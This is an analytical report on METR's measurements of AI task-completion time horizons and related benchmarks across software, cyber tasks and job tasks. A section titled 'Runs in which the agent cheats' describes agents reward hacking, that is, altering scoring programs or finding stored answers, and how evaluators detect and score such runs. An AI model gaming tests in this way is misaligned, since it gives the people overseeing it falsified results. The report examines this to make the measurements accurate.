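METR's first data set, from March 2025, gave a doubling time of about seven months. In January 2026, METR got the same result for the whole period, but its doubling-time estimates for recent years became shorter.

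| Models released | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Yearly growth, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The start year affects the doubling time more than the task set does. Starting in 2024 instead of 2019 cuts it by about half, while switching to the new tasks cuts it by about a fifth at most. The match in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR reused the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them on the new tasks.

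The recent estimates of doubling time became shorter because the horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose. The horizons of two GPT-4 versions from 2023 fell by 35% and 57%, to about three and a half minutes each. The horizon of GPT-5, from August 2025, rose by 55% to 214 minutes. METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The removals and changes mostly dealt with confusing descriptions, scoring errors and tasks on which an agent could easily cheat. METR has no rigid rule for choosing tasks, and it thinks the new ones probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

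The software that runs the agents also had some effect. METR replaced its own system, Vivaria, with Inspect, an open-source one from the UK AI Security Institute, and tested five models on the original tasks with both systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, and OpenAI's o3's fell from 94 to 78. Much of this may be chance, but o3 and the older GPT-4o scored significantly better on the old system.

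The second revision came in November 2026 with the report by Kinniment and colleagues. Newsroom America describes the added tasks as more open-ended and far longer for humans than those in the original suite. Faisal (2026), relaying an account by The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. In that account, the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year.

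METR's original chart gave a doubling time of seven months, but both news reports give it as four, which makes the new figure of 3.6 months look like a slight acceleration. The four-month figure is close to the later estimate of 131 days for models released since 2023. The new doubling time is about 110 days, between the 131 and the 89 of the January revision, so the longer tasks have left the recent rate within the range METR had already published.

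GPT-6 Astra also allows a rough test of the three January rates, since it came out a little over nine months after Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 320 minutes. Astra's predicted horizon is about 15 hours with a doubling time of 196 days, 24 hours with 131 days, and 49 hours with 89 days. Its horizon of about a 40-hour work week is closest to the prediction from the fastest rate. This is only one model, on a different task set, and the 320-minute figure could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Still, a forecast based on the long-run trend would have been much lower.

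Forecasters in the field have underestimated AI progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that in January she gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026, already somewhat above the long-run trend. By March, when she was working at METR, she expected more than 100 hours.

### The 50% and 80% horizons

Whether a new model looks like a large advance can depend on the success rate required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gave METR's first estimates of that model's time horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. For GPT-5, released three and a half months earlier, *tdko's Shortform* (2025) listed METR's figures as 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes. Between the two models, the 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon grew by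 two minutes. At that growth rate, the 80% horizon would take about two and a half years to double.

The Decoder concluded that Opus 4.5 excelled mainly on longer tasks. That may be right, but the contrast depends on METR's decision to estimate a separate β for each model. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons depends on β, which a handful of results on long tasks can change considerably. If all models shared a single β, doubling the 50% horizon would always double the 80% horizon.

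In a METR research note from March 2026, Barry found that a shared β predicted held-out results better than a separate β for each AI. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with 12 measures of predictive accuracy, and the shared β did better on 11. Much of the apparent stall at 80% could therefore be noise in the estimates of β. But the comparison averages over 26 AIs, so it can't show that Opus 4.5 in particular was as steady as its predecessors.

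Because the 50% and 80% trends have been similar over the long run, METR expects the same pattern at higher levels of reliability. It does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. If 1% of the tasks had errors that made them unsolvable, even a perfect agent could not score above 99%.

### Runs in which the agent cheats

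An agent can pass a task without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, it might alter the scoring program or find a stored copy of the answer. METR looks for reward hacking using language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change their scores.

For most models on METR's chart, dealing with cheating was a matter of cleaning the data, but it determined the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR assessed in June 2026. The model's 50% horizon is 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scores the runs in which it cheated. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to over 16 months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

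The gap can be this large because horizons are very sensitive to success rates. On the example curve above, with β = 0.5, if a more lenient rule raised the log-odds of success by the same amount at every task length, enough to lift the success rate on 256-minute tasks from 50% to 80%, the 50% horizon would become nearly seven times as long.

Every rule for scoring runs in which the agent cheated can bias the results. Counting a cheated run as a failure assumes that the agent could not have solved the task honestly, which may be false if cheating was merely quicker. Counting it as a success credits the agent with work it did not do. Leaving it out assumes that agents cheat equally often on tasks they could solve and tasks they could not, although an agent has more reason to cheat when it is stuck. Counting cheated runs as failures is most relevant to employers, since a falsified result is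 useless to them. However, it gives only a lower bound on what a model could do if it tried.

### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

METR can measure a model's time horizon only if the model fails some of METR's tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR nearly ran out of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, would fail. By Cotra's count, METR's set includes 19 software engineering tasks that should take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

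METR's estimate for the model was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that interval spans 13 months of progress. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In April, Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months might be a statistical artefact. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

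Adding harder tasks helps. The January revision raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the point estimate. But long tasks are expensive to time, and METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original horizons took contractors eight hours or less.

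METR also averages only the successful attempts, which can make its times too short. If one person finishes a task in three hours and three others give up, METR can record a three-hour task, although a typical professional would need longer or would never finish. METR thinks its times are more likely to be too long, however, because its contractors know less about the project than an employee would.

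ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with the uncertainty in human times included, which made the intervals 14% wider. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The author notes that AI wrote practically all of the code for this analysis.

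The doubling time stays stable when all the recorded human times are off by the same factor. If every recorded time is twice the true one, every horizon is also twice as long as it should be, and the line on the chart moves up without becoming steeper. The doubling time can change only if the ratio of recorded to true time varies with task length. For example, if a recorded tenfold increase in task time were really an eightfold increase, a doubling time of 89 days would become about 99.

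ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled contractors. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are shorter than an average contractor would need, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows. No one can check this unless METR releases data on who attempted which task.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He objects to the small and, in his view, biased sample of people, and to the artificial tasks. To support the second objection, he cites METR's own paper, which lists systematic differences between the tasks and real work. The tasks are scored automatically and lack interaction with others, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish mistakes.

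The sample of people is a serious problem for estimating the length of any particular horizon, but ErnestScribbler's results suggest that it matters much less for estimating the doubling time. The artificial tasks are a bigger obstacle to forecasting automation. METR does not dispute that they differ from real work, and it found in its original paper that agents did worse on messier tasks. The trend is still meaningful, because agents have become able to complete longer artificial tasks.

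*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) also warns against treating horizons as fixed properties of a model. It applies METR's method to Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, and compares the logistic curve with one in which success decays exponentially with human time. The two curves ranked the models almost identically and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. But the horizons depended on whose times the researchers used as the human baseline, the type of task and the mix of attempts available for each model.

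### Unequal steps on the time scale

METR assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption by replacing METR's straight line with a spline, a flexible curve. Their only essential constraint was that difficulty can't fall as human time rises. METR had earlier tried a separate spline for each AI, but this didn't improve its predictions. Nguyen and Fithian instead used one shape for all 26 AIs, estimated from all their results.

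Because of the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, equal steps on the chart don't represent equal increases in difficulty. Human time may not predict success at all within that range. If it doesn't, a model's horizon can move from 4 to 15 minutes with very little change in its success rate on tasks of any length.

Nguyen and Fithian compared the spline with the straight line on held-out tasks. They divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four, so that no test task came from the same family as a training task. The spline predicted the results better, but the evidence for this comes from all the AIs combined, since the improvement for most individual AIs was too small to distinguish from chance. Some of the new horizons for models in the 2–15 minute range fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

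The spline and the straight line nearly coincide for the strongest AIs, which is the most important result for forecasts. The flat range mainly affects models of the GPT-4 era. It could still distort a trend that starts in 2024, when a frontier model such as GPT-4o had a horizon of about six minutes. Going from six minutes to half an hour is more than two doublings on the chart but requires only a modest gain in ability.

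This distortion has little effect on METR's own estimates, seemingly by luck. The straight line is fitted to an AI's results on every task, so the horizons closely follow the general ability scores that Nguyen and Fithian estimated. Those scores account for 99.6% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizons.

The uneven scale may matter more as tasks get longer because, as Cotra suggests, difficulty might stop rising steadily. Several people can't usefully split the work of debugging one failed test, but a month-long software project often consists of many smaller jobs coordinated by a plan. If an AI can do each of those jobs and manage the plan, a project of several months may be little harder for it than one of two weeks. A small gain in ability could then extend its horizon from weeks to months.

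Cotra doubts that this will work completely, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. But she notes that agents had already written a browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months, from very precise specifications. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, since a team can work on separate parts at once.

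Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing success rates at fixed task lengths alongside the time horizons. If the rates for 4-minute and 15-minute tasks are almost the same, a change in horizon between those lengths means little. Publishing the rates would also show whether those for one-week and one-month tasks have started to converge.

### Rivals to exponential growth

Forecasting with a steady doubling time assumes that growth will stay exponential. METR compared three trends for models released from 2019 to March 2025. In a linear trend, the horizon gains the same number of minutes every year. In an exponential trend, it grows by the same multiple every year. In a hyperbolic trend, each doubling is faster than the last until the horizon becomes infinite on a particular date. The exponential trend fitted much better than the other two. The choice is less clear for more recent data, where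 Moss found that straight, accelerating and levelling trends all fitted equally well.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) also propose an alternative to exponential growth. The alternative that would change forecasts most is an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first, grows fastest at half its ceiling, and then levels off. METR rejects this curve because it sees no sign of growth slowing. It adds that when only the early part of an S-curve is visible, small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

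Results from later models can rule out some S-curves. If growth had been fastest at GPT-5's horizon of 214 minutes, the ceiling would be twice that, or about seven hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was higher, at 12 hours, but its interval extended down to 5.3 hours, so it didn't rule out a seven-hour ceiling. A horizon of a work week rules out that ceiling but not a higher one. If growth is at its fastest now, at about 40 hours, the horizon will never exceed 80 hours, and the chart so far would look much the same.

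The data since 2019 show growth speeding up, and a steady exponential fitted them slightly less well after the January revision than before. *metr time horizons now 10x year* puts the pace at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and links the increase to the expansion of reinforcement learning. A company can expand this kind of training very quickly while it uses a small share of the computing budget, but once the share is large, the training can grow only about as fast as the budget. The post therefore forecast a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November is also about tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not yet appeared.

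## Comparisons across domains and benchmarks

Software accounts for only a fraction of remote-work tasks, which by some measures make up about 35% of tasks in the US economy (Ho, *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, 2025). Extending the software trend to other work requires an assumption about how the two compare, and people easily confuse two such assumptions. One is a common level, which means that a model with a two-hour time horizon in programming also has a horizon of about two hours in, say, bookkeeping. The other is a common rate, which means only that both horizons double equally often.

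Suppose horizons in bookkeeping are 50 times shorter than in programming and both double every four months. Bookkeeping is then 5.6 doublings behind, a constant delay of just under two years. If bookkeeping horizons double only every eight months, they take almost four years to reach today's programming horizon, and they reach a horizon 16 times longer than that about five years after programming does.

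### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

In July 2025, METR, in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, put several domains on one scale. It ran almost no new experiments. Instead, it chose nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many frontier models and some basis for estimating how long the tasks take people. It then fitted a version of its usual curve:

success rate = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(horizon / task time)))

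The new term *c* is the chance of guessing correctly. It is 1/4 for a multiple-choice question with four options and 1/1000 for the AIME, an American mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. When the task time equals the model's horizon, the predicted success rate is halfway between *c* and 100%, or 62.5% with four options.

Some benchmarks publish separate scores for easy, medium and hard tasks, and METR could use these to estimate both the horizon and β, the drop in the log-odds of success each time a task doubles in length. Others publish only an overall score, which isn't enough to estimate both, so METR set β to 0.6, the average on its own software tasks, and searched for the horizon that would produce that score.

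METR considered a horizon meaningless where task length hardly affected success. It excluded benchmarks on which more than half of the models had a β below 0.25, equivalent to a slope of −0.83 for a tenfold increase in length. The job tasks in Mertens and colleagues' study have a slope of −0.27, which would be far too shallow to meet this threshold.

Few of the benchmarks came with proper human timings, and the substitutes were sometimes very rough.

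| Benchmark | Tasks | Source of the human times |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | Time notes by two experts per question |
| MATH | Contest mathematics | METR's Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 problems |
| Mock AIME | Harder contest mathematics | A three-hour exam divided among 15 questions, with the longest assumed to take five times as long as the shortest |
| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | Kwa's rule of thumb of 8, 20 or 40 minutes, from his own interview practice |
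| OSWorld | Operating a computer from images of the screen | Length of recorded demonstrations |
| WebArena | Tasks on websites | Recorded human attempts |
| Tesla FSD | Driving without the driver taking over | Distance converted to minutes at assumed speeds |

Where METR knew how often people failed, it lengthened its task times to account for the failures. People completed 72% of the OSWorld tasks, so METR counted a two-minute demonstration as a task of about 2.8 minutes.

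On science questions, contest mathematics and programming, frontier models had fairly similar 50% horizons, ranging from 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubling every two to six months. METR's own software tasks were in the middle, with a horizon of about 100 minutes and a doubling time of about four months. Computer-use horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate, which put them about two years behind. Tesla's driving system improved far more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months. METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential.

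### How similar the rates are

A horizon that doubles every two months grows 64-fold in a year, while one that doubles every six months grows fourfold. Two domains that started level at the ends of this range would therefore be 16 times apart after a year. Tesla's horizon grows about 1.5-fold a year. That rate may reflect the company more than driving in general, since METR thinks Tesla's competitor Waymo is probably far ahead, though METR could not get the data it needed.

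For computer use, the evidence that time horizons are short is stronger than the evidence for how fast they are growing. In May 2025, according to Ho, the best system completed 42.5% of OSWorld's tasks, while people completed about 73%, with a median time of 112 seconds. A model that succeeds about half the time on tasks of roughly two minutes must have a 50% horizon of roughly two minutes, whatever the slope β. But the estimated doubling time is proportional to β, and METR had to use the value from software tasks. If the true β for computer use were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the same rise in scores would mean that horizons were doubling twice as often.

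METR ran into this problem when it checked its method on LiveCodeBench, where it could estimate β directly. The true β was much higher than 0.6. Using 0.6 gave high-scoring recent models horizons that were far too long, which made growth look faster than it was.

The two-year delay in computer use may not last if its main cause is inaccurate clicking, because better clicking could quickly improve results on tasks of every length. OSWorld reports inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of 550 examined failures. Inaccurate clicking is a less convincing explanation for the delay on WebArena, where models can read the structure of a web page as text.

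Computer-use scores have since risen a great deal. In March 2026, OpenAI reported 75.0% for GPT-5.4 on a revised version of OSWorld, slightly above the human score. If all the tasks were equally long and β were 0.6, going from 42.5% to 75% in ten months would take 2.3 doublings, or one about every four months. This is consistent with a common rate, although the calculation uses the same borrowed slope and doesn't account for the changes to the benchmark.

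Horizons can grow at different rates even for the same models. Current models usually write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models without this step on 43 benchmarks from different domains. Frontier models such as GPT-5.5 then had a 50% horizon of about three minutes, and this horizon had doubled roughly once a year since 2019. METR's software horizons doubled almost twice as often over the long run. The comparison is loose because the tasks were different, but it suggests that much of the growth in horizons depends on models writing out their reasoning. Work that leaves little room for this may not follow the software trend.

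Some tasks don't fit METR's time-horizon scale. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR calculated that the model's success rate would not fall below 50% until the videos were more than 1,000 minutes long, far longer than any in the test. A longer video doesn't necessarily make a question harder, and people can skip through it. The price of a freelance programming job also didn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. METR suggests that a plain success percentage may be more informative in such cases.

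A time horizon measured in one domain can be very misleading about others. Ho cites a calculation by his colleague Tamay Besiroglu that computers in the early 1990s already had time horizons of hours or days in chess. The calculation assumes a speculative link between chess ratings and human thinking time, but those computers could not do office tasks that take people hours.

### Cybersecurity

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has repeatedly estimated the doubling time for cybersecurity tasks, and its results show how quickly such an estimate can become outdated. In each task, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained target, for example by reverse engineering a program. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It reports the 80% horizon and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results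 comparable. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months for autonomous AI cyber capability. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months for models released since late 2024, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Over two years, the first figure implies 8-fold growth and the second 34-fold growth. Leaving out any single model kept the later estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then performed far above both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

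By this point AISI's tasks had become too easy. Only six of them took experts eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 always solved five of them, and always solved the sixth too once AISI removed the token limit. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

Estimates of the doubling time for offensive cyber tasks up to early 2026 are close to those for software. AISI re-analysed METR's data and found that 80% horizons on software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the safety research firm Lyptus Research used METR's method with ten security professionals and found that cyber horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 and every 9.8 months since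 2019. Lyptus estimated a 50% horizon of about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 with a limit of two million tokens, while METR's software estimate for the same model was about 12 hours. The token limit may explain some of the difference, but horizons again seem to be growing at a similar rate from a different level. Because hacking and writing software are closely related skills, the similarity is weak evidence about accounting or law.

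Comparing success rates avoids the problem of the slope. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, put success on apprentice-level cyber tasks at 50%, up from just over 10% in early 2024, a gain of roughly 1.2 log-odds a year. Success on the job tasks studied by Mertens and colleagues rose by about 0.36 log-odds a year, less than a third as much. The studies used different graders and models, but if the contrast is even roughly correct, an ordinary office worker would see much slower change than a security tester.

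AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, or simulated company networks. It did not use them for time horizons because it had only two in early 2026. Performance on a newer and harder range, Zero Energy, has since jumped abruptly. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the range's research network in every completed run (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 for GPT-6 Astra.

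One all-or-nothing task can't provide a growth rate, since even steady improvement would look like a jump. Zero Energy was also easier than a real target because no staff responded to the attack, and a mistake in its router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

### One number for many benchmarks

The research organization Epoch AI maintains a capability index, which doesn't need human times. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* uses item response theory, a method by which exam designers compare pupils who sat different papers. It estimates an ability for every model, and a difficulty and a steepness for every benchmark:

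expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−steepness × (ability − difficulty)))

In an invented example, two benchmarks have a steepness of 0.1 and difficulties of 140 and 170. The formula predicts that a model with an ability of 150 will score 73% on the easier benchmark and 12% on the harder one. If its successor reaches 165, the predicted scores are 92% and 38%. The 15-point gain in ability raises the predicted score by 19 percentage points on the easier benchmark and 26 on the harder one.

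An index can compare models tested on different benchmarks. If a 2023 model has results only on easy benchmarks and a 2026 model only on hard ones, models with results on both kinds connect the two. The index can therefore cover many years, even though individual benchmarks become too easy within a few years.

Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which was above the trend for reasoning models released before GPT-6 Astra.

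Epoch has also changed how it calculates the index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a method with better-justified uncertainty estimates. Tim H (2026) objects that the new version depends on how Epoch treats perfect scores (*Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*). The formula only reaches 100% at infinite ability, so Epoch has to count a perfect score as something slightly lower. With a steepness of 0.1, counting it as 99.9% (log-odds of 6.9) instead of 99% (4.6) would raise the ability implied by that single result by 23 points, or about a year and a half of progress, although the model's other results would pull the estimate back. The choice mostly affects the newest models, because they have the most perfect scores.

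The size of an index point is arbitrary. If Epoch doubled every ability and difficulty and halved every steepness, the predicted scores would stay the same, but progress would be twice as many points a year. Comparing the rates of progress in two periods is safer because the size of a point cancels out. But saying that progress was "twice as fast" in one period still assumes that equal gains in log-odds are equal amounts of progress. On a scale that grew by a fixed percentage for every index point, a steady rise in the index would look like acceleration.

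METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 rests on such a comparison. The true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is AI speeding up its own development). With only public models, one could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate, as thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The acceleration became clear only when METR included unreleased models. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic withheld the most important evidence as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

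### What a dominant factor shows

An index with one number per model works well only if benchmarks rank models in much the same order. In statistical terms, a single factor then accounts for most of the differences in scores. Even then, abilities can grow at different rates.

Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 20%, 50% and 80% in programming and 20%, 24% and 28% in bookkeeping. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, so one factor explains all the variation, but programming improved more than seven times as much. Epoch's formula accounts for such differences by giving each benchmark its own steepness. A yearly gain of 15 index points raises the log-odds by 1.5 on a benchmark with a steepness of 0.1 and by only 0.3 on one with a steepness of 0.02. Someone who knows a model's index score can predict its results on both benchmarks, but only after estimating each benchmark's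 steepness from other models' results.

A dominant factor can also appear because models improve over time. Between 2023 and 2026, they improved at almost everything, so almost any two scores rose together, even if the underlying skills were unrelated. Comparing models from the same few months is more informative. If the best of them at programming is also the best at reading charts and operating a computer, a general ability is a reasonable explanation. If different models lead at different tasks, a single index leaves out other factors.

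These further factors can be too small to affect the overall ranking and still decide whether a model can do a particular job. In early 2025, a forecaster with a perfect index of general ability would have missed that computer use was two years behind mathematics. Computer use is a large part of many office jobs, so the predicted date for automating them would have been wrong.

### Predicting scores from training compute

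If a model's ability rises by a fixed number of points with each tenfold increase in training compute, the formula above predicts an S-shaped curve for each benchmark. METR notes that Epoch and others have found such curves when plotting scores against compute, model size or release date.

An S-curve is easiest to extend from the middle. At an ability of 130 and a steepness of 0.1, the expected score is 1.8% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 170 and 0.25% on one with a difficulty of 190. On a 100-question test, that is about two correct answers versus none, a difference barely distinguishable from chance. But if the index keeps rising by 14 to 15 points a year, models will reach 50% on the easier benchmark well over a year before they do on the harder one. Forecasts of timing are therefore least certain for the tasks that models can't yet do, which matter most for predicting automation.

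Scores on real benchmarks are also less regular than the formula, and they did not improve smoothly on most of the tests that Lourie, Hu and Cho examined. Averaging across many tests can hide this, because a sudden rise on one may offset a stall on another. A forecast can therefore be accurate for an index but poor for most of the tests in it.

Compute also explains less of the difference in progress between periods than a simple scaling law would suggest. According to 80,000 Hours, METR ruled out more computing power as the explanation for Anthropic's faster progress. METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind this number, so it deserves little weight. If METR is right about compute, a scaling law based only on compute would have missed the speed-up.

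### From benchmarks to work

Scores on many benchmarks rise together, and there are two plausible explanations. Skills may carry over, so that a model trained to solve mathematics problems also gets better at contract work. Or companies may be training for all the well-known benchmarks at once. If skills carry over, performance should also improve on tasks that have no benchmark and that nobody trains for. If they don't, performance on those tasks should fall behind.

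Benchmark scores alone can't easily distinguish these explanations because benchmark tasks have so much in common. METR points out that they are nearly always cheap to run and score, which also makes them suitable for reinforcement learning, since a program that can grade a test can also supply the reward during training. METR expects benchmarks to be easier for models than real work in the same domain, but does not know whether real work is harder by a constant factor or whether performance on it improves at a different rate.

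Researchers inside and outside METR have disagreed about whether AI performance improves more slowly on benchmarks that more closely reflect economic output. In the discussion below Ho's essay, one commenter expected that it would, while Kwa predicted that such tasks would be harder by a constant factor but that performance on them would improve at similar rates. Later scores on OSWorld fit Kwa's prediction, but they don't settle the question because OSWorld is itself a benchmark that a program can score.

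The choice of domains could also make progress look more uniform than it is. Researchers have little reason to publish a benchmark on which no model will make progress for years. METR thinks benchmarks may tend to appear in domains that are about to improve, which would leave slow domains out of the sample. The sample had hardly any domains with short horizons, and METR could not say whether such domains catch up or stagnate. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend mostly on skills that none of METR's benchmarks cover.

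Benchmarks can also share an omission, such as the need to find missing context. Ho went through emails he had received and asked why AI had not dealt with them, although current models write a reasonable email faster than any person. In most cases, the model would have needed to know about an earlier conversation or his own preferences. A typical benchmark task includes all the necessary information, so scores on dozens of benchmarks could rise together without any progress on this problem. The remedy may also have little to do with the model. Ho suggests that fully automating email might require people to record many of their conversations, which would create privacy problems.

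Success rates vary widely even within one occupation at one company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents had a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code that runs finished models.

This unevenness greatly affects automation dates, because a job is fully automated only when AI can do its slowest-improving essential task. Suppose a job has two essential tasks, each eight hours long, and models have a 30-minute horizon in both. The four doublings needed to reach eight hours would take 16 months at four months per doubling, but more than six and a half years at Tesla's 20 months. An index that averages over both kinds of task would give a date in between, when AI could do one part of the job but not the other.

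## Job tasks graded by experienced workers

Benchmarks tend to cover work that is convenient to test. Mertens and colleagues instead started from O*NET's list of what people do in their jobs, and had people experienced in those jobs judge the results. Their study is therefore a direct check on whether the pattern METR found in software also holds for other work.

### From a job description to a graded answer

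O*NET lists 18,786 tasks. GPT-4 estimated that AI could save at least 10% of the time on 11,768 of them (62.6%). That threshold is well below the 50% used in an earlier study of jobs' exposure to AI by Eloundou and colleagues. GPT-5 then wrote six instances of each task, each no longer than about 150 words. It also checked that each instance required only text, included all the necessary information and represented a meaningful part of the original task.

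In an instance that takes about five minutes, a restaurant's till has failed and a waiter has to write three separate bills for a table of five, with half-price appetizers, two tax rates and a gift card. In one that takes about a week, a training specialist has to design a nine-month leadership programme for a manufacturer with 1,200 employees.

The researchers gave the instances to 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. All the models received the same prompt, which limited answers to 700 words. For each instance, a worker graded the answers of five models on the 1-to-9 scale, based on how a manager would see them. In the restaurant example, one model failed because it put the full price of a shared dish on two of the bills. Other failures were less clear-cut, such as an answer to a hotel scheduling task that included an assurance that it met the labour budget but no total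 of the hours.

The graders lived in the United States and had at least six months' experience in the occupation. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and did not tell them that AI had written the answers. They discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected because of problems such as failed attention checks or implausible task times. The July 2026 version of the study has 60,845 gradings of answers to 12,078 instances of 6,648 tasks.

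### Success, task length and the speed of progress

An answer counted as a success if it scored at least 7, and 60% of answers did. The median task instance would take a person 2.75 hours, and 10% of instances would take 25 hours or more.

The pooled slope was −0.27. If models succeed on 60% of one-hour tasks, this slope implies that they succeed on 53% of ten-hour tasks. With the slope of −1.08 that the researchers calculated from METR's software data, the success rate on ten-hour tasks would be 34%.

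To measure progress over time, Mertens and colleagues used only the best models of each quarter. These models' success rate on 1.5-hour tasks rose from 60% to just over 70% between mid-2024 and late 2025, with a fitted gain of 0.41 log-odds a year. Combined with their slope of −0.31, that gives the doubling time of 2.7 months. At that pace, the failure rate would take 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve.

Their revision of the study supports their preference for success rates over doubling times. The first version, from March 2026, had about 17,000 gradings and gave a doubling time of 3.8 months and a failure halving time of 2.4 to 3.2 years. The revision had more than three times as much data, and its estimate of the doubling time was 29% lower, while its estimate of the halving time was only about a tenth lower.

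The two measures even disagree on whether models are improving faster at acceptable work or at excellent work.

| Grade required | Doubling time | Failure halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or more (minimally sufficient) | 2.7 months | 2.2–2.8 years |
| 8 or more (average worker) | 2.4 months | 2.3–3.1 years |
| 9 (superior) | 1.6 months | 3.2–4.5 years |

Only the doubling times support Mertens and colleagues' description of progress as "even faster" at the stricter standards. In log-odds, 2025 models' lead over older ones was similar at all three standards, at 0.37 to 0.44 for a 100-minute task. The doubling time is shorter for superior work largely because the curve is flatter there. The halving time is longer because most answers still fall short of a 9, and a high failure rate takes longer to halve at the same rate of gain in log-odds.

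### Differences between job families

O*NET groups occupations into job families, and Mertens and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each of 22 families. The table shows nine of them.

| Job family | Success rate | Average task time | Slope | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 65.5% | 2.9 hours | −0.39 | 0.11 |
| Architecture and engineering | 55.1% | 21.3 hours | −0.34 | 0.08 |
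| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours | −0.29 | 0.06 |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours | −0.28 | 0.06 |
| Business and financial operations | 55.6% | 13.7 hours | −0.18 | 0.06 |
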